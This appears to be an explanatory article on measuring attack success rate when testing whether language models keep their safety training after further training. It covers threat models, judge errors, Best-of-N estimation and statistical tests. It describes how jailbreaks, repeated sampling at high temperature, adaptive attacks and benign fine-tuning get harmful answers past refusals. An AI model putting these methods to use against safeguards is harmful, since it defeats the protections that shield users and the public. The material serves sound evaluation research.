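# Attack success rate as a measure of whether AI models keep their safety training

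## What attack success rate is and how it is used to track retained safety

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a language model to give a response that a judge counts as harmful. If a tester tries 200 harmful requests and gets harmful answers to 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, calls it the most widely used metric of language-model safety. Researchers use ASR to rank models and attacks. They also use it to follow one model over time, as developers train it further and customers adapt it to their own data. A retention comparison checks whether safety training has survived such changes by comparing the ASR of an earlier release or checkpoint (a saved state of the model at one point in its training) with that of a later one. A rise from 2% to 40% looks like a loss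 of safety and a steady 2% looks like retention, but whether either reading is right depends on how the two rates were measured.

### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

During pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns from an enormous body of text, some of it about harmful subjects. Developers therefore train the model again before release so that it refuses harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two common methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly, and direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

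A safe model should refuse harmful requests and keep answering all others, and *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) includes both requirements in its definition. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, each with a detailed refusal, and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so that the model would not learn to refuse whatever sounds dangerous.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a jailbreak as an input text that gets past a model's safeguards and draws harmful content out of it. Jailbreaks include role-play, social engineering and computer-optimised strings of characters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made their models harder to jailbreak, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

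Refusal can also weaken without an attacker. When a customer fine-tunes a model (trains it briefly on a specialised set of examples), it can become more willing to answer harmful requests even if the examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models with an ASR near zero reached as much as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples, while their usefulness fell far less. They propose that safety training leaves the model's knowledge of harmful things in place and mostly teaches it a route, late in its computation, from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. To check this, they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer at the point where its answer begins, and compared the strength of refusal words with that of compliance words. In the safety-trained model, the refusal signal overtakes the compliance signal in the late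 layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rises, but the compliance signal rises earlier and higher. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening, without retraining, cut ASR by 50%, which suggests that the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

One popular explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens safety training is gradient conflict, in which a few of the examples happen to push the model's parameters in a direction that undoes that training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the most conflicting examples, on the least conflicting and on a random selection, and refusal broke down to a comparable degree each time. So conflict may be enough to cause the damage, but it isn't necessary. Other explanations in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* are that safety training affects only the first few words of an answer, that it sits in a small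 fraction of the parameters, and that fine-tuning lets a model revert towards its pre-trained state, which was shaped by vastly more data. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

If Guo and colleagues are right that a model refuses when one signal outweighs another, further training can shrink the margin between the two signals without reversing it. A test that records only "refused" or "complied" will not show this change.

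### The five ingredients of a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attack goals achieved, where a goal is usually one harmful request. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, and a tester may make one attempt at a goal or several hundred. To compute an ASR, the tester has to settle five things.

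ASR depends partly on the set of requests used to test a model. Many studies share standard collections such as AdvBench and HEx-PHI, but a collection can be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that an earlier study had presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine raises a model's ASR, even though the model may have done nothing wrong.

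The attack method turns each request into the prompt that the model receives. The simplest method sends the request unchanged. The requests and methods together make up the attack suite.

ASR also depends on the decoding settings. A language model computes probabilities for the next word, and a separate rule picks one. The best-known setting, temperature, controls how often the rule picks a word other than the most likely one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) represents the model as a distribution over outputs and the decoding rule as a separate operator applied to it. ASR measures the two together, since the same model can refuse a request in one sample and comply in the next.

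The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of computation, that the attacker is allowed for each request. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. One complies with a request at once, and the other refuses nine times before it complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Counting attempts is also crude, because an attempt with one kind of attack can take orders of magnitude more computation than an attempt with another. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore measures the budget in arithmetic operations.

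Last, a person or a program has to judge whether each response counts as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues describe two automatic approaches, which are searching the response for stock refusal phrases and asking another language model to judge it. They find that there is no agreed definition of a successful attack, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any response that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.

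Written out with all five ingredients, for a model $M$, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M;\,D,T,\varphi,k,J)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le j\le k} J(y_{ij},x_i).$$

Here $D$ is the set of $n$ requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$, $T$ is the attack method, $\varphi$ is the decoding settings, and $k$ is the number of attempts allowed per request. The judge $J$ scores $y_{ij}$, the response to the $j$-th attempt at request $x_i$, as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The maximum is 1 if any attempt succeeds. The formula gives one-shot ASR when $k=1$ and any-of-$k$ ASR when $k>1$.

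Published formulas usually include fewer variables. Guo and colleagues write ASR as a function of the model alone, and Ehghaghi and colleagues write it as a function of model, attack and budget. Leaving out the other variables does no harm within a study that holds them constant, but the same symbol may stand for different functions in different studies.

In a hypothetical example, a tester uses one attack prompt for each of ten requests and sends each prompt three times at a moderate temperature.

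| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | harmful | refused | harmful |
| 3 | refused | harmful | refused |
| 4 | refused | refused | harmful |
| 5 | refused | harmful | refused |
| 6 to 10 | refused | refused | refused |

The ASR is 20% (2 of 10 requests) if only the first attempt at each request counts, and 50% if one success in three attempts is enough. Eight of the 30 attempts succeeded, and that 27% is a steadier estimate of one-shot ASR than the 20% from first attempts alone. If a stricter judge looks for usable content and finds none in the answers to requests 3 and 5, the any-of-3 figure drops to 30%, while the first-attempt figure stays at 20%. If the tester makes the model always pick the most likely word, all three attempts at a request return the same answer, so the extra attempts make no difference. If the tester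 sends the ten requests without the attack, the model may refuse them all, for an ASR of 0%. And if the tester replaces requests 6 to 10 with five mild questions that the model answers and the lenient judge flags, the any-of-3 ASR is 100%.

The model received no training between these measurements. If someone tested an earlier checkpoint with one attempt and got 20%, then tested a later one with three attempts and got 50%, comparing the two figures would make it look as if the model had lost safety when it had not.

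### Forgetting a task and forgetting safety

Machine learning already has a settled way to measure whether a model has lost something it once learned. The field of continual learning studies models that learn one task after another, and its main worry is catastrophic forgetting, the collapse of an old skill during training on a new one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave each of $T$ tasks its own test set, held out from training, and scored the model on every test set after every task. If $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, then backward transfer is

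$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right),$$

the average change between a task's score just after the model learned it and its score at the end. In one of their experiments the 20 tasks were images of handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each task. An ordinary network that made five passes over each task's data finished with a backward transfer of −0.40, an average loss of 40 percentage points. A recent survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), also lists a forgetting rate, which starts from a task's best earlier score instead of its first one. With only two tasks, backward transfer shrinks to the score after minus the score before, and that is the form of a retention comparison.

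The subtraction works for digits because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that each task's examples come from one fixed probability distribution. The held-out images are a random sample from that distribution and stay the same when the network changes, so accuracy on them estimates accuracy on all the images the task could supply.

Alssum and colleagues apply this scheme to safety, treating safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. They aim to keep the loss on the safety data (roughly, how far the model's outputs stray from the intended responses) about where it was. This loss is as well defined as digit accuracy, but they report their results as ASR on three collections of harmful requests, with one language model as the judge. A good score on either measure means that the model still refuses the kinds of requests that someone wrote down beforehand.

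Real attackers are not limited to that list. Someone who wants a harmful answer can read the refusal, reword the request and try again until something works. In older research on image classifiers, attackers could make only small changes to a given picture, which limited the attacks to consider. Rando and colleagues see no comparable limit for language models, because any input might be an attack if it produces a harmful answer. They add that training datasets are now so large, and so rarely disclosed, that properly held-out test sets hardly exist any more. This year's model may well have been trained on attack prompts published two years ago, so it could refuse those prompts and still give harmful answers to newer ones.

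The property of interest is therefore a worst case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* defines adversarial robustness as

$$1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak{A}}\mathrm{Risk}(a,f),$$

where $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of admissible attacks on the model $f$ and the supremum is, in effect, the risk under the most damaging of them. Any ASR that a tester obtains with one admissible attack is then a floor under that worst case, leaving aside sampling error and mistakes by the judge. A retention comparison subtracts one floor from another, and two floors can stay level while the worst cases above them move apart.

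Researchers disagree about how wide $\mathfrak{A}$ should be. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, want evaluators to assume an attacker who knows the defence and has ample computing power, as is normal in computer security. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply in effect that real attackers have budgets, so a defence is good enough if it makes attacks sufficiently expensive. Chouldechova and colleagues leave the choice open but ask testers to write down a threat model stating what counts as harmful, which requests matter and what the attacker may do. The threat model defines what a retention comparison is meant to measure, which a list of prompts can't do by itself.

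### Three quantities with one name

Published work applies the name ASR to three different quantities, and the difference lies mostly in the attack method.

Many fine-tuning studies measure attack success rate (ASR) without using an attack. Both Guo and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues measure how often a model complies with harmful requests in plain wording, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the baseline ASR. This measure suits the damage that the first two groups study, because a model that complies with such requests has clearly lost its refusals. It is a weak guide to subtler damage, since a model can score 0% and still comply when a well-known jailbreak is used.

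Other studies measure the success of fixed attacks, which are prompts written in advance and used unchanged on every model. Nasr and colleagues say that tests of defences commonly reuse collections of these prompts, and object that the prompts were effective against earlier models, when they were published. Testing against known attacks can still be useful, because even a minimal standard can distinguish between models. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, evaluates leading models against widely accessible jailbreaks in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its minimal standard calls for safeguards against a designated set of these jailbreaks, and several leading models do not meet it. FAR.AI plans to update the standard, which will keep it relevant but make results harder to compare across versions.

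The last quantity is the success rate of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model or defence under test. For instance, an attacker program may revise its prompt after each refusal. This rate can be much higher than the rate for fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and achieved an ASR above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found an ASR near zero.

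The same result, such as a model keeping an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% after further training, can therefore mean quite different things in two papers. Retention comparisons are also harder to interpret when attacks keep changing, because the prompts that tested the earlier checkpoint are no longer the ones an opponent would try on the later one. This raises the question of whether adaptive attacks should replace fixed ones. Fixed attacks give both checkpoints the same test, but the later model may have been trained to pass it. Adaptive attacks are closer to what an opponent would do, but they test each checkpoint with different prompts. One possible compromise is to repeat an adaptive attack on every checkpoint with the same method, attacker model and budget, letting only the prompts vary.

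## What a success rate estimates: theory and worked calculations

Whether testers should reuse fixed prompts or repeat an adaptive attack on every checkpoint depends on what they want the attack success rate (ASR) to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues draw on measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. Their framework sets out when it makes sense to compare two ASRs. Elementary probability then shows how far a comparison can go wrong.

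### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical clinical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on the standard one. These rates describe the patients in the trial, but the researchers want to draw conclusions about future patients. They therefore use the rates to estimate two unknown quantities, the shares of all such patients who would survive three years under each treatment. Statisticians call such an unknown quantity an estimand. Concluding that the new treatment is better is a further step, because side effects and cost may matter too. And if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be invalid however large the sample.

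An ASR is an estimate in the same sense, and its estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds. To define that probability, Chouldechova and colleagues write the threat model as three components, $(s,\mathcal D,\mathcal C)$:

- One can think of the success criteria $s$ as an expert who applies a company's policy without ever making a mistake. The judge is only a stand-in for this expert.
- The goal distribution $\mathcal D$ is the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about. The requests in the test set are a sample from it.
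- The conditions $\mathcal C$ are the limits on the attacker, including the number of attempts.

For a single attempt at each request, the estimand is

$$a=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[\,s(y,x)=1\,\right],$$

where $y$ is the model's response to the attack on request $x$.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two conditions are sufficient for two ASRs to support a conclusion about which model is safer. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. A precise definition is not enough, because a tester could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure this perfectly without learning anything about safety.

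Coherence can fail even when two studies use the same model and the same requests. Suppose an attack has two prompt templates, and one works on requests 1 to 5 of a set of ten while the other works on requests 6 to 10. Each template alone has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some published work uses "Top-1" for the best single template's rate, while other work uses it for the share of requests on which at least one template works. Many attacks also have adjustable settings, such as the number of rounds of conversation. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers usually report results for only a few settings, and they want researchers to publish how much the ASR varies across the settings.

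### Applying the two conditions to a retention comparison

In a retention comparison, the two estimands should share the same threat model and differ only in the checkpoint attacked. The difference between the estimands is then the effect of the training between the two checkpoints.

Two tests can lack conceptual coherence even when the same team runs both, as is often the case. A company can revise its usage policy between releases, so that a response that counted as harmful last year is acceptable now. A team can also add a new category of requests to its test set. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current practice offers no principled way to match the difficulty of requests across categories, so the new category may make the whole test easier or harder to pass. Either change can shift the ASR even if the model stays the same.

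A less obvious mismatch arises when testers tune their attack prompts on the earlier checkpoint and reuse them on the later one. The first rate then measures a direct attack, with prompts built against the model being attacked, while the second measures a transfer attack, with prompts built against a different model. If prompts work less well on a model they weren't tuned on, the ASR will fall even when the training between checkpoints did nothing for safety.

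Measurement validity can fail even if the tester repeats the same procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of developers who add a benchmark to a new version's training data without the testers' knowledge. The testers run the same benchmark on both versions, but it no longer measures the same thing on the later one. Published attack prompts raise the same problem in a retention comparison.

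The procedure doesn't have to be identical either. To assess the risk of toxic speech from a system used in Canada, evaluators need a single definition of toxicity but different tests in English and French. The same reasoning supports repeating an adaptive attack on each checkpoint (a re-run procedure), because the threat model stays the same even though the prompts differ. The tester does need an attack that is about equally good at finding weaknesses in both checkpoints. If the attack is better suited to the earlier model's way of refusing, the later model will look safer than it is.

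### One attempt or many

The number of attempts belongs to the conditions $\mathcal C$, and it has a large effect on the estimand. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that at least one attempt succeeds when each has a success probability of $p=0.01$. The chance is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that ranked one attack above another, with success rates of 89% and 31%, but the higher-ranked attack had 392 responses per request to choose from and the other had one.

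Independence is a reasonable assumption when a tester repeatedly sends the same prompt at a temperature above zero. It does not hold for an adaptive attack that uses each refusal to improve the next prompt.

Some requests are harder than others, so $p$ varies, and any-of-$k$ ASR is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over all requests. Putting the average $p$ into the formula gives a different answer. The curve is concave in $p$ (it rises steeply at first and then flattens), so for a given one-shot ASR $\bar p$, any-of-$k$ ASR is highest when every request has the same $p$. It is lowest when each request either always or never succeeds, because extra attempts then change nothing. Therefore

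$$\bar p\;\le\;\mathrm{ASR}_k\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

A one-shot ASR of 1% is compatible with an any-of-100 ASR anywhere between 1% and 63%.

Further training can change how success is spread over the requests. Two invented cases show how this affects a retention comparison. In case A, the attack always succeeds on 20 of 100 requests before training and never on the other 80. After training, every request has $p=0.2$. In case B, half the requests have $p=0.02$ before training and the other half have $p=0$. After training, the attack always succeeds on 5% of the requests and never on the rest.

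| Case and checkpoint | One-shot ASR | Any-of-10 | Any-of-49 | Any-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A, after | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| B, before | 1% | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| B, after | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In case A, a tester would find perfect retention with one attempt at each request but a collapse with 49, because the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts is $1-0.8^{49}$, or about 0.99998. A similar discrepancy can arise without any training, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature can spread success over more requests while barely changing one-shot ASR.

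Case B is worse for the tester because the two measures move in opposite directions. One-shot ASR rises fivefold, which looks like lost safety, while any-of-100 ASR falls from $0.5\times(1-0.98^{100})$, or about 43%, to 5%. The two checkpoints' ASR curves cross between five and six attempts. Both measures are correct, and which checkpoint is more dangerous depends on the attacker. The later one is more dangerous with ordinary users who ask once and give up, and the earlier one with someone who uses a script to resend each request a hundred times.

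### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making 1,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so testers want to predict the result from a smaller test. The simplest way is to estimate $p$ for each request from, say, 100 attempts and put the estimate into the formula. This is unreliable for hard requests. If $p=0.002$, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts produce no success at all. The estimate of $p$ is then zero, and so is the predicted chance of success in 1,000 attempts, although the true chance is 86%.

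Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), which estimates how $p$ is distributed across all requests instead of treating each request separately. They assume $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density piles up near zero, so many requests are very hard to break.

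The share of requests that resist all $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over this distribution. Multiplying $(1-p)^k$ by the density only raises the exponent of $(1-p)$, so the integral has an exact solution:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_k=\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}.$$

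Here $B$ is the Beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $k$ the last ratio is close to $k^{-\alpha}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

So ten times as many attempts multiply the share of unbroken requests by $10^{-\alpha}$. A large $\alpha$ means that resistance crumbles quickly. (At one point the paper describes a small $\alpha$ as the sign of fast-growing risk, but its own formulas give the opposite.)

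In practice Feng and colleagues fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of successes per request in a small test of $m$ attempts each. Their best-performing version also uses the any-of-$m$ ASR from that test as an anchor:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests and all 12 combinations of three kinds of automated attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. It included 10,000 attempts at every request to measure the actual ASR. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted any-of-1,000 ASR with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simple method. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where the actual ASR was 88.6%, SABER predicted 82.5% and the simple method predicted 67.0%.

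The formula also works backwards. Feng and colleagues define Budget@$\tau$ as the number of attempts per request at which any-of-$k$ ASR reaches a target level $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Budget@}\tau\approx m\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR}_m}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

They used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts would be needed for an ASR of 95% in three combinations. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223, respectively.

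Budget@$\tau$ could be useful for comparing how well checkpoints retain safety training because it measures safety by the effort an attacker needs. Suppose two checkpoints both have an any-of-100 ASR of 60%, but $\alpha$ is 0.4 for the earlier one and 0.3 for the later one. Budget@90% is 3,200 attempts for the earlier checkpoint and about 10,200 for the later one. Small errors in $\alpha$ can change the budget just as much, so relying on such a difference would require a careful estimate of $\alpha$.

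SABER assumes that each request has a fixed $p$ and that attempts are independent, which again excludes attacks that learn from refusals. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and request set, so a tester has to fit them again for each checkpoint. SABER also assumes that the success probabilities roughly follow a Beta distribution. In statistical checks by Feng and colleagues, 9 of the 12 combinations were consistent with that assumption. The others had borderline results or unusually many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

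A Beta distribution also assumes that every request can succeed, so the predicted ASR always climbs towards 100% with more attempts. For the earlier checkpoint in case B, where half the requests have $p=0$, the true ASR levels off at 50%. Feng and colleagues describe adding a parameter for the share of unbreakable requests. But after 100 failures, a tester can't easily tell a request with $p=0$ from one with $p=0.001$.

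*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) put the Beta assumption to a harder test by using data from 100 attempts to predict results at 10,000. On two small Qwen models, the fitted Beta curve's estimate of the share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other. A five-parameter alternative to the Beta curve was off by a factor of about 1.2. The exponent, which should settle at $\alpha$, kept growing with the number of attempts, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. SABER therefore looks dependable for predictions about ten times beyond the data, but less so for predictions a hundred times beyond it.

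Biroli also warns that at very large budgets, once the attacker has broken nearly every request in a finite test set, the rest of the curve depends on the single hardest request. The curve's shape then reflects which requests the test set's writers chose more than how safe the model is.

### Mistakes by the judge

An ASR counts the responses that the judge flags, while the estimand concerns the responses that really meet the success criteria. Two error rates connect them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. With one attempt per request,

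$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two equally safe systems, both with a true success probability of $a=0.5$. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's responses, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's. The ASRs differ despite the judge's equal accuracy because it misses more harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless responses from the second.

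If the judge's error rates are the same for both checkpoints, a retention comparison suffers only moderately. Subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}]-\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}]=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}}).$$

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true rise from 2% to 40% appears as a rise from about 12% to 42%. The change shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result by solving the first formula for $a$.

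Training often changes how a model writes, and this may change the judge's error rates, as happens with some fine-tuned models. The ASR can then rise or fall while the true rate stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system under test. In a retention comparison, that means checking the judge against human labels on both checkpoints.

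There is good evidence that judges' error rates vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, which model looked safer depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

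Error rates also vary between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The average ASR across three models was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed merely translated the request back into English. They caution that disagreement between two judges does not alone prove either one wrong, because the judges may be using different definitions of success.

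False positives distort the ASR most when harmful responses are rare. In Biroli's experiments, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of responses and another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. A blind human audit of one of the models agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Repeated attempts make the problem worse because one false positive is enough to count a request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if a judge's mistakes are independent, an FPR of 1% with 50 attempts per request would produce a measured ASR of about 39.5% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The inflation would be smaller if the mistakes were concentrated on the same few requests.

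### Sampling error and paired tests

Even with a perfect judge, another sample of requests would give a somewhat different ASR. If a tester draws $n$ requests at random from the goal distribution and tries each one once, the variance of the ASR is $a(1-a)/n$, and the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At an ASR of 20%, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 requests and about 4 with 440. The formula does not work near zero, where many safety-trained models score. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 requests could still have a true rate of about 3%. The margin also leaves out any bias in how people choose the test requests, which they usually write or pick by hand.

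Making more attempts at each request reduces the margin only if the same request sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In case A, averaging 49 attempts at each request would cut the later checkpoint's margin from 8 points to about 1, because all the uncertainty there comes from chance differences between attempts. The earlier checkpoint's margin would stay at 8 points, because each request either always or never succeeds, so repeating it adds no information. Testing more requests reduces the margin for both checkpoints. In simulations with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimate of $\alpha$ from about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

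A retention comparison involves two ASRs, each with its own error. If each checkpoint were tested on a separate sample of 100 requests and both ASRs were 20%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 11 points. Usually both checkpoints are tested on the same requests. A request that is less likely to succeed on one tends to be less likely to succeed on the other, so part of the error cancels out.

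*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to check whether compressing a model has reduced its accuracy, and the same method works for ASR. It looks only at the items whose result flips. In a retention comparison, let $b$ be the number of requests that flip from a refusal to a harmful answer, and $c$ the number that flip the other way. If the true one-shot rate has not changed, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction. The exact one-sided McNemar test therefore computes the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. A very small probability is evidence that the true ASR has risen.

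Suppose the ASR on 100 requests rises from 20% to 28%. If the two results are treated as independent, the probability of such a rise by chance alone is about 9%, above the usual 5% threshold. If 10 requests changed from refusals to harmful answers and 2 changed the other way, the McNemar test gives about 2%. If 20 changed to harmful answers and 12 to refusals, it gives about 11%. Both cases produce the same two ASRs, so readers can't run the McNemar test unless the study publishes its results for each request.

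The fewer requests flip, the greater the gain in precision. For a typical compressed model, with accuracy near 50% and about 10% of items flipping, Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the results as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. At an ASR of 20% with the same share of flips, the margin of error for the difference on 100 requests is about 11 points if the results are treated as independent and about 6 points if they are paired.

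Some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed, because of random sampling or, at temperature zero, tiny rounding errors. Kübler and colleagues therefore reject an earlier proposal to measure damage by the number of flips. But flips that balance out can hide a real change. In case A, one attempt per request at each checkpoint would produce about 16 flips in each direction, and the McNemar test would correctly show no change in one-shot ASR. With any-of-49 results instead, about 80 requests would flip towards harmful answers and none would flip back.

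## Experiments on unchanged models: decoding settings, random seeds and attack budgets

If a tester measures the same model twice with no training in between, any difference in ASR comes from the measurement. Several groups have run such experiments, and their results indicate how large a difference between two checkpoints must be before training is the likely explanation.

### Decoding settings

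In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that they could get harmful answers from safety-trained models by changing only the decoding settings. They tried 49 configurations, which varied the temperature, top-k (which limits the choice to the k most likely next words) or top-p (which limits it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to p). They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, compared with 31% for a leading gradient-based attack, which uses the model's own parameters to optimise a string of characters.

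This is the comparison of 392 responses with one from the worked calculations. For the decoding method, Huang and colleagues took eight responses per request under each of the 49 configurations, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. For the gradient-based attack, they optimised each prompt for 500 steps and took one response at the end. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would try 392 of the gradient-based attack's 500 intermediate prompts and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

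The unequal number of attempts doesn't rule out an effect of the settings, so Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They used the same 100 requests and 49 configurations, but drew 49 responses to every request under every configuration, or about 240,000 responses per model. This lets them separate the effect of the settings from the benefit of trying again. One-shot ASR should rise under any settings that make the model more willing to comply. If the attacker merely benefits from repeated attempts, any-of-49 ASR can rise while one-shot ASR stays level.

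On the 13B model, one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, which included two (1.5 and 2.0) that Huang and colleagues had not tried. Any-of-49 ASR rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. The two measures differed because, as temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but with 49 attempts even a small chance usually produces a success. Case A in the worked calculations is an extreme version of this pattern. On the 7B model, one-shot ASR rose noticeably with temperature, so the flat result may not hold for other models.

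Part of the 2023 finding still holds. Someone who can raise the temperature and keep asking will get harmful answers from a model that usually refuses, without writing an attack prompt. There is much weaker support for the claim that certain settings make a single answer more dangerous. These figures don't support the claim that changing the settings works better than the gradient-based attack, although a fair test might still confirm it.

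Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. An earlier study tested 17 kinds of jailbreak with about 50 attempts at each of 160 requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best reached an ASR of 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. A single plain attempt gave 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model 50 times each in plain wording, at a temperature of 2.0, and got 83%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two groups used different judges and many of the requests were harmless. They still suggest that much of a jailbreak's any-of-50 ASR can come from making 50 attempts.

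Further training can make a model's word probabilities flatter or more sharply peaked, which would affect retention comparisons much like a change in temperature, even if the tester used identical settings on both checkpoints. A tester who also measures repeated requests without the jailbreak on each checkpoint can see how much of a change in any-of-k ASR is unrelated to the jailbreak.

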